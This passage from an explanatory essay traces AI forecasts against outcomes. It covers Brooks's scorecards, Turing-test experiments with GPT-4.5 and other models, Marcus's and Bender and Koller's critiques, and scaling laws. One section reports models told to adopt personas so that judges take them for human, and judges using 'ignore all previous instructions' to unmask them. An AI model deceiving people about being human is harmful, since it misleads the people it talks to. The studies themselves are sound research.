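These steps limit how much of the change anyone can credit to size. OpenAI hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to work out how much of ChatGPT's skill came from a better pretrained model and how much from the further training. The pretrained model supplied the knowledge and the fluency, but a forecaster who had correctly predicted only the size of language models in 2022 would still have expected a clumsier conversation partner than ChatGPT.

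### ChatGPT and Brooks's scorecards

ChatGPT came out a month before the earliest date Brooks had given for even a laboratory demonstration. He later recalled that by the new year some people were calling language models the saviour of mankind and others its destroyer, and that he had told both sides to calm down. But he also noticed that press coverage of ChatGPT hardly mentioned the Turing test, and he thought the new programs' performance, though inconsistent, "pushes way past the old comparisons".

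In his January scorecard, Brooks (2024) judged that half of his prediction about conversation had come true. ChatGPT could now listen and speak, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it had no lasting memory, only the text of the current conversation. His judgement seems fair, since his original wording required both abilities. It also means that ChatGPT did not count as an early arrival, which would have proved his prediction wrong.

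Brooks graded himself more generously on another prediction from 2018, that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published papers on it. He claimed this as a success, with language models as the next big thing and the 2017 transformer paper as the publication, though he admitted to some luck with the dates. Transformers are deep neural networks, so they are not technically beyond deep learning. But Brooks had told a reader in 2018 that he meant a new "poster child" for AI and a new wave of hype, and language models fit that description. He concedes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

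### Imitation games with language models

ChatGPT made it worth running Turing's game again with ordinary people as judges. An online game called *Human or Not?* drew about 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Temtsin and colleagues report that players identified the chatbots correctly 60% of the time. But some players pretended to be chatbots, which makes the result harder to interpret.

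Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran more careful experiments. They began with a version in which the judge talks to one partner, and judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and GPT-4o in 77%. A judge who finds it hard to decide in this version can call everybody human. Turing's original game prevents that because the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to say which is which.

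*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the results of this harder game, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human whom a judge had to identify. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes. They analysed 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had about eight messages.

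Some models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA served as a check that judges were paying attention. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. The 15-minute figures come from *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

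| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

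Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if judges did not do significantly better than chance. This rule is lenient because it is easier to meet when there are fewer games. GPT-4.5 without a persona met it among the Prolific judges by winning 32 of 76 games, but would probably have failed if it had won the same share of twice as many. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona doesn't depend on this rule, because judges in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more than half the time.

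ELIZA's 27% also shows how little the Goostman announcement meant, since a program from the 1960s came within three points of the 30% that the 2014 organisers had treated as a pass.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without any change in the model's size. Temtsin and colleagues compare the personas in Jones and Bergen's earlier experiments to Eugene Goostman, because the instructions told the model to be young, sassy and bad at maths. The comparison has some merit, but low expectations help a machine less when the judge is also talking to a real person. The judge then has to find the machine more convincing than the human, not just excuse its mistakes.

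Instruction tuning may have made the models easier to catch. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most often right when they relied on how a partner handled questions, or on the partner not knowing something any AI should know. A well-tuned assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, so to pass as human it has to suppress some of what it was trained to do. GPT-4o, without a persona, did no better than ELIZA. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models "have the ability to appear human-like," but perhaps less ability to work out what that would take.

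Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, but few did either. Bergen now thinks that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that the traits that won these games are not the intelligence Turing had in mind.

### Without a time limit

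Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute experiment with 205 new people from Prolific and conversations fixed at 15 minutes, which typically had 22 messages. Judges had taken GPT-4.5 for the human 76% of the time, and they took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, but these are different models, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. A better comparison is LLaMa 3.1, which Prolific judges took for the human 65% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the second. The extra time may have helped people somewhat, but they still could not reliably tell it from a human.

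Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They removed the time limit, put the players in supervised rooms and excluded computer science and philosophy students. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge out of 37. They also ran the game Turing used to explain his idea, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games. On their reading of Turing, a machine passes if it fools judges as often as the men do, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of that.

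They suggest that short time limits may explain other researchers' positive results. Their own data give this little support, since game length did not predict whether the judge was right. LLaMa 3.1 and GPT-5 also both passed at 15 minutes, slightly longer than the average Canterbury game against the computer. The Canterbury model was older, and its instructions asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, an unusual combination for a student chatting. But the model can't be the whole explanation either, because ELIZA fooled about a fifth of judges online, while GPT-4-Turbo fooled only 3% in Canterbury. The Canterbury judges were evidently harder to fool, perhaps because they could take as long as they liked and had nothing else to do.

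If Jones and Bergen's games count, a machine passed Turing's test about 27 years before the earliest date he predicted in 1952. No machine is on record as passing an untimed game against Turing's own benchmark, but nobody seems to have tried that version with a current model and a good persona.

Neither experiment tests what happens when the same two partners talk again the next day. In January 2026, Brooks changed his verdict on his conversational agent prediction to "too optimistic", because he thought language models still lacked a memory of past events and did not keep learning from experience. He wrote that researchers were working on both but had more work to do. A program that saves notes and rereads them before each conversation might satisfy some users, and Brooks's 2018 wording doesn't clearly rule it out. But he now wants an agent that talks as if it understands how people's lives,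 feelings and expectations change over time.

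## The critics who said that predicting words could not be enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since before GPT-3 that a program trained only to predict text could not reliably keep track of changes, even in the number of trophies on a table. He often made the case with Ernest Davis, who had written most of the Winograd schemas. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more radical argument, that a program cannot learn what words mean from text alone.

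Both arguments include predictions about what such programs would get wrong, which anyone can check, and a claim about understanding, which is much harder to check. The critics often treated a wrong answer as evidence for the claim about understanding.

### Counting trophies and cookies

In his essay for The Gradient, Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment in an old philosophical dispute. Nativists such as Kant and Noam Chomsky hold that people are born with some structure for language, or for space, time and cause. Empiricists such as Locke hold that experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 was a network trained on 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in grammar or idea of an object. Marcus therefore considered it an unusually good test of Locke's view, and wrote that "so far it has failed".

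Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency and noted that it stayed on topic and kept using the characters it was given. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but when the place was Mykonos, a Greek island that presumably appears less often in text, it wrote "Creole". It also miscounted the trophies and gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. GPT-2's accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot test that Marcus presented in December 2019.

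Marcus explained these mistakes by the difference between predicting a sentence and interpreting it. It is easy to predict that a sentence about trophies will end in a number, but getting the right number requires keeping a record of what is on the table and updating it when another trophy is added. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) calls such a record a cognitive model. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU had one around 1971. It kept a description of a set of blocks and their positions, which it updated and reasoned from. Without such models, Marcus wrote, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but failing unpredictably when circumstances differ from their training data.

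The strongest version of his argument is about situations that nobody has described. Everyday events combine in far more ways than any collection of text can cover. A program that has learned only which words tend to follow others will do well on subjects with plenty of text, such as Athens, and badly on subjects with little, such as Mykonos. More text would reduce these gaps but not eliminate them. A program that updates a record avoids this problem because it adds one trophy to the count in the same way, whichever table the trophies are on.

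The weak step in this argument is the assumption that people have to build the record into the network. A network needs some method of doing the sum to predict the right number every time, and training might produce one because it lowers the loss. GPT-2's mistakes show that its training had not produced a reliable method, but they don't rule out that a larger network's training could.

Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had told the New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people easily understand sentences they did not predict, such as Shakespeare's comparison of someone to a summer's day. His example shows that a listener can understand without predicting, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that predicted perfectly would understand.

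### GPT-3 and the glass of juice

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts in August 2020. In one, a person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis suggested that these words often follow phrases about being unable to smell a drink. In another prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. In GPT-3's continuation, the host sawed the door in half and removed the top.

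They judged that a hundred times more data had helped, "but only a bit". They also expected GPT-3's defenders to say that it knew the answers if people asked in the right way, and tried this themselves. When asked to choose between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a fair complaint about reliability, although one right answer out of two options is weak evidence about GPT-3's knowledge.

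Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 tests behind the article. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless", with good reason. They had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that it answered sensibly. Their marking was also strict, and when GPT-3 had a diner without a spoon ask a neighbour to share one, they marked the answer as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. The tests show that two experts looking for failures could find many, but the totals don't measure how often GPT-3 failed on ordinary questions.

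### The same prompts in later models

In *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander used Marcus's examples to predict the future of image generators. A reader had told him that they made mistakes because they lacked a model of the world, and Alexander agreed to bet that larger generators would not make those mistakes. As evidence, he gave the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It passed five to seven, depending on how strictly one marks. He then gave it six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored it 4.5 out of six.

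The doubtful cases show how much the results depended on the grader. GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander found this reasonable, since Americans don't usually tell one another that they speak fluent English. When he asked instead for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, its answer was English.

Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, another blogger gave it all fifteen prompts and judged every answer correct. The table shows how different models answered some of these prompts and one about frogs from Marcus and Davis's own tests.

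| Situation | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five | – | Three | Correct |
| Four plates with one cookie each | 24 | – | Four | Correct |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | At my mom's house | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Correct |
| Six frogs on a log; two leave, three join | Seventeen | Seven | Five | – |
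| Grape juice in cranberry juice | – | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Correct |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | – | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with excuses for the court | Correct |

Alexander marked the answers in both tests himself, knew which model had written them, and had just made a bet on the subject. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline.

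This flaw matters because GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that an unchanged model gets each of six prompts right half the time. It would still get at least four of them right about 34% of the time, so 4.5 out of six is weak evidence that GPT-3 had improved since 2020. The prompts that GPT-2 failed are better evidence. If they were about as hard as Marcus's pilot test, a model no better than GPT-2 would pass five or more of the nine only about 2% of the time. The informal post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* also reports that GPT-3 handled every one of Marcus's GPT-2 examples that its writer tried.

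*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) avoided the bias by rerunning 80 examples, including ones GPT-3 had passed. It reported 40 successes (50%), compared with 45% two years earlier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-3 had also got worse on some prompts, including the one about the frogs. But Davis and Marcus noticed that the new version was much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject. Their scoring didn't capture this improvement, because it counted saying that grape juice had killed someone and suggesting a fork for soup as one failure each.

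GPT-4's fifteen out of fifteen is less likely to be luck, but it could owe more to memorisation, because most of the prompts had been online for more than two years by then and Alexander's post included several right answers. The blogger who tested GPT-4 changed the wording of a couple of prompts and found that it did just as well, which makes memorisation less likely.

### Marcus's reply and his bet

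Marcus replied to Alexander the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but denied that this had solved the underlying problem. He and Davis had listed kinds of failure, such as poor physical and social reasoning and losing track of objects, and he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a larger model had solved any of them. He attributed the improvement to larger stores of word sequences. OpenAI might also have added his examples to its training text, but outsiders could not check.

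He also said he had never expected every example to last. He and Davis had run only about 150 tests of GPT-3, through someone else's access, enough for what he called "a pretty good hunch". The important question for him was whether the same kinds of failure would recur, and new failures were still easy to find. Researchers had just discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. On his first try, Davis wrote that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added the phrase. In GPT-3's output, burying the cow would take a few hours and the birth of a new one nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

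Davis collected more such errors in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He described them as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and left out about ten correct answers to questions about one story.

Marcus then offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. The bet was conditional on OpenAI giving them unrestricted access and on GPT-4 having basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

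The bet would have settled little, since determined experts can find mistakes in people's reasoning too. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, while GPT-3 got 63%. He suggested that the ability to model the world comes in degrees and develops out of simpler pattern-matching as a brain or a network grows. One child's score is only an anecdote, but it shows why how often a system fails matters more than whether it ever fails. Marcus conceded that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers per attempt".

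Nobody seems to have run the proposed test on GPT-4. After its release, Marcus publicised new mistakes it made on questions such as which word comes third in a sentence. One reader who tried such questions did not notice that GPT-4 had got one wrong. These errors were real, but they involved counting words and letters rather than the objects, time and cause his bet had been about.

In a second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that Alexander had made him sound as if he claimed proof when he was offering evidence. Marcus put the chance that AI would need a new paradigm to reach general intelligence at 90%, and the chance that it would need to manipulate symbols explicitly at 80%. Alexander's figures implied 60% and 34%. Both therefore thought a new paradigm more likely than not, and disagreed mainly about what it would be.

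### The octopus

Bender and Koller's argument does not start from mistakes. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a link between form and something outside language. In their notation, meaning is a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

"Climbing towards NLU", by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, defines meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention a speaker could use it to communicate. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. The paper argues that a program trained only on text can't learn how the two are related, however much text it reads, because the text contains expressions but no intentions.

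They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus has never seen rope or a coconut, so it uses a reply that B gave to similar messages: "Cool idea, great job!" This may satisfy A, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it can't connect the words to real things.

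The philosopher John Searle had already imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any of it. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect. Bender and Koller's argument is partly a prediction about behaviour, because they deny that a system trained only on form could answer that well and say it would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

They tried the idea on GPT-2. They prompted it with a plea for help from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only some sticks. One of its five continuations was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals". It produced seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any program trained only to predict text.

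Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was out of date almost immediately. Their paper appeared at a conference in July 2020, two months after OpenAI described GPT-3. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, GPT-3 could add and subtract numbers of two or three digits, though it did poorly on large ones. Language models also did better with numbers that are common in text, which suggests that memorization helped.

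Later models leave less doubt that predicting words can teach arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models that had no instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic, and they correctly answered between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions. It also found that the models had separate pathways for different digit positions, which looks more like a procedure than a memorised list of sums.

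Bender and Koller could reply that text containing sums and their answers is more than pure form. They made a similar point about computer code. They argued that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to run them, though they granted that programs on GitHub include tests pairing inputs with outputs, from which a suitably equipped learner might pick up some meaning. But if worked sums also count as more than form, ordinary web text is full of them, and nobody has built the "pure" language model Bender and Koller describe.

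They also exempted systems trained on tasks other than text prediction, such as comprehension questions with marked answers. This exemption arguably covers ChatGPT, which was trained on human rankings, so its success in conversation is weaker evidence against them than the arithmetic done by models that had only been pretrained.

### How much meaning text can supply

Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 poll of language researchers, wrote a detailed answer called *To Dissect an Octopus*. The blogger Gwern Branwen had given GPT-3 Bender and Koller's prompts and found that it got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Michael thought this missed the point, because the bear stands for any new situation and GPT-3 may have recalled published advice about wildlife. But he also thought the octopus argument was very weak as a prediction. It implies only that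 the octopus would eventually fail some test, so passing any particular test can't refute it.

He thought that GPT-2's failures also proved little. The octopus had practised imitating B, which was the task it had to perform. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, where false or unusual statements can be more common than obvious truths. People may write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk". A model could therefore know the correct answer and still produce something else.

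Michael's main objection concerns how much the octopus would be missing. Suppose it has learned from messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and washed-out to saturated, but doesn't know what any of the colours look like. It swims to the island, and A shows it examples from the two ends of each scale. It can now recognise lavender, although A has never shown it anything lavender. Michael asks when the octopus learned what the word means, and the only answer he can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land".

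Bender agreed in an online discussion that once a learner has a "toe hold", it can learn a lot from the structure of language. The remaining disagreement is about how large the toehold has to be. Michael's scales, like the octopus, are a thought experiment, so they show only that a small toehold might be enough.

He thinks text may already contain some toeholds. A Java test might begin `assertEquals(f(x),` and then give the value that *f* should return for *x*. To predict that value, a model has to work out what the function does. The line needs no special label, because predicting it correctly lowers the loss just as any other correct prediction does.

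Michael does agree with Bender and Koller that a language model has no built-in category for facts. It learns from encyclopedias, news reports and common beliefs, which overlap heavily with the truth but also contradict one another, and nothing in next-word prediction identifies which statements are true.

### A useful machine or a theory of the mind

The psychologist Steven Pinker joined the debate in 2022 and largely agreed with Marcus and Davis. But he separated the question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from whether larger models are a good way to build useful machines, since a machine can be useful without working as people do.

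Mistakes about juice and frogs are only part of Pinker's evidence on the scientific question. He wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. (At 150 words a minute, OpenAI's figure of 300 billion tokens is closer to 3,000 years, which hardly weakens the point.) Children also need other people to learn a language. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, and Bender and Koller cite Dutch children who watched German programmes without learning German. These differences in learning would remain even if a later GPT made no mistakes, so better output can't refute this part of his case.

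He was less accurate on the practical question. He doubted that each larger model would avoid the previous one's blunders. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show off its abilities, because it could not take in or express intentions. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and within three years American newspapers were publishing machine-written articles. Users can state their intentions in the request, even if the model has none of its own.

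### Which failures lasted

Most of the failures that Marcus and Davis found in prompts of a few sentences were gone within three years. Keeping track of events over a whole book has taken longer. The most encouraging result came from Wan and Chen's story-tracking system, which resembles the updated record that Marcus had called for, although it works with a language model. He might count that as a success for his side, since he said in 2022 that using a language model as one component of a larger system with an explicit memory would be a new paradigm.

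The warning about facts has lasted longest. Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". Five years later, the newspaper audit found far more invented claims in articles flagged as AI-generated than in human ones. One possible reason comes from Michael's point about facts. A network can learn a general procedure for addition from many examples, but no procedure gives the year two churches merged. A model that has not stored the date may give a plausible one instead.

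No output could disprove some of the critics' claims. Marcus wrote of GPT-2 that whatever looked like genuine understanding "is an illusion", which someone could also say of a perfect answer. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

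Michael recalls a similar answer from 2015, when someone asked Leora Morgenstern what it would mean if a statistical system passed the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC). She replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." He accepts that tests can be flawed, but warns that anyone who always responds this way is closed to all evidence.

Bender (2024) still held that a language model gets clues about which words are similar from the patterns of words in text, along with many biases, "and nothing like understanding". Under the octopus paper's definition of understanding, this conclusion follows from what the model trains on, so no answer the model writes could disprove it.

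Marcus said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if a future "GPT-10" could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and say when to laugh. The model would have to be a bigger GPT-3, with "no extra bells and whistles". ChatGPT and GPT-4 were further trained on human feedback, so he could fairly say that they and models like them don't count.

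## How larger models came to do what was thought out of reach

GPT-3 was little more than a larger GPT-2, yet it could do sums that Bender and Koller had thought impossible for a program trained only to predict text. What a model still has to learn once its grammar is good helps explain how this could happen.

### What remains after grammar

In one of the LAMBADA passages, someone escapes a stifling kitchen and eats a breakfast of buttered toast and fresh fruit under a tree, where even the water tastes good. Paperno and colleagues ask for the last word of "It almost made up for the lack of …". The answer is *coffee*, a word that does not appear earlier in the passage.

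From grammar alone, we can tell only that the next word should be a noun. The topic narrows the choice to food and drink, but the words most closely tied to the scene, such as *toast* and *fruit*, are wrong because the person already has them. To favour *coffee*, a model must somehow represent that people often drink it at breakfast and that this person has only water. The probabilities below are invented, and the penalty is −ln of the probability, as in training.

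| What the model uses | Probability of *coffee* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| Grammar and topic | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Grammar, topic and what is missing from the meal | 0.40 | 0.9 |

Training lowers this penalty as it does any other. But once a model has learned the common patterns, a growing share of the remaining penalty comes from words that depend on facts, plot or reasoning.

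Gwern Branwen, the blogger who tried the octopus prompts on GPT-3, described the order in which language models learn skills in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He measured the penalty in bits per character. An untrained program starts at 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people score about 0.7. These rough figures show how the gains shrink as the skills get harder.

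In a sentence saying that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that picks *he* or *she* at random adds one bit to its prediction error. Averaged over the sentence's 70 or so characters, this is less than 0.02 bits per character, yet every reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Calling a dead character alive can ruin a story, but it adds even less to the average error because the occasion comes up so rarely.

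Gwern concluded that only true understanding would be enough for ideal prediction. Even if he is right, his conclusion applies to a perfect predictor, and little follows from it about what training will produce in practice. He noted himself that the harder skills might need more text than exists, or that a model might use up its capacity memorising facts. The only way to find out was to train larger models and test them.

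### The power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI in the months before GPT-3. They trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*꜀ / *N*)^0.076, with *N*꜀ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Here *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that turn tokens into numbers. The loss *L* is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Each doubling of *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so it cuts the loss by about 5%. For models of GPT-2's and GPT-3's size, the formula gives:

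- 1.5 billion parameters: (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 58,700^0.076 ≈ 2.30 nats
- 175 billion parameters: (8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.076 ≈ 503^0.076 ≈ 1.60 nats

Raising e to these powers gives perplexities of about 10 and 5.

These values come from the formula, not from measurements of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The formula assumes ample text and training that continues until the model stops improving. Applying it to 175 billion parameters is also a large extrapolation, since that is more than a hundred times the size of the largest model used to derive the formula. Kaplan and colleagues gave a separate rule for how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, which is learning the quirks of its training text. For 175 billion parameters, the rule gives about a trillion tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

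Brown and colleagues nevertheless found that the trend in loss against training compute continued for two more orders of magnitude, with only small departures. Gwern used that trend to estimate GPT-3's loss at 1.73, a perplexity of about 5.6. In the same unit, his figures put GPT-3's loss about a quarter below GPT-2's. He wrote that the loss had halved, but his GPT-2 figure is in bits and his GPT-3 figure is in nats.

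The shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth fortyfold, the loss changed by only a few percent. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, the recurrent networks of the 2010s, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where coherence depends most on the model. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' earlier finding that LSTMs make little use of distant text. Gwern thinks recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at much greater expense, but nobody trained one at GPT-3's scale at the time, so this remains a guess.

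### Too many parameters and too little text

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computing power between larger models and more training text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." If computing power grew tenfold, they recommended making the model about five times as large and using only about twice as much text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found, using more than 400 models, that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, both should roughly triple. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about as much computing power as was used for Gopher, an earlier model four times Chinchilla's size.

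| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | About 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. At Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters, GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens. People who judged the method by GPT-3 were therefore judging an inefficient version of it. A forecaster who went by parameter counts alone would have ranked Chinchilla last of the three.

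Hoffmann and colleagues changed the recipe without overturning the main finding. Loss still fell predictably as models grew, provided the text grew with them.

### What the average hides

The power law predicts a model's average loss over all kinds of text, which is a poor guide to any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum (an invented figure), and a model learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.01. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, but its average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00045. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two training runs of the same model differ by about 0.02, more than forty times as much, just because they start from different random numbers. Nobody could therefore tell from the average loss that the model had learned to add.

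"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" pointed out that the overall growth of an economy doesn't reveal which inventions are behind it, and that a smooth fall in loss similarly "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Gwern wrote that he didn't know what a larger successor to GPT-3 would be able to do, and knew of nobody who did.

People could thus accept the power law and still expect little from it. A forum post written after GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. This prediction was consistent with the power law.

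Loss is still useful for comparing models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. The link weakens when the training text differs. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models with equal loss can score differently on the same tests. In either case, researchers have to train a model to a given loss before they can see which abilities come with it.

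### Learning a task from the prompt

The loss did not predict GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Engineers had usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples, which changes its parameters. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user types some solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in GPT-3's context window.

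In one test of GPT-3, each example was a word with a stray mark or space between its letters, followed by an equals sign and the clean word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession". The last line stopped at the equals sign, and the model had to work out from the earlier lines what came next. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so memory is unlikely to explain the improvement. But GPT-3 could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

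Brown and colleagues suggest that models acquire this skill because web pages often repeat a small task many times. A vocabulary list, for instance, gives a series of words with their translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better, so training reinforces the skill.

Small models benefited much less from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, worked examples raised GPT-3's score but lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty points. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions correctly, whereas GPT-3 answered 30% correctly with examples in the prompt. Someone who tried prompting with examples in 2019 would have had good reason to think it was interesting but not very useful.

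OpenAI's researchers thought it plausible that giving a model a task in its prompt would work better with larger models, because loss improved with size. They published this hypothesis in the same paper as the result, so it does not count as a forecast. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or mostly recognises one it met in training. Recognition seems likely for translation, which is common on the web, and less likely for removing stray punctuation from words.

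GPT-3's arithmetic is another case where memorization explains little. Given examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17 of them. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate the answer rather than recall it.

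### Sudden abilities

The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit sums right and fewer than 10% of harder arithmetic problems. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a typical graph, the smaller models do no better than guessing, and then the score rises steeply as models get larger.

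| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
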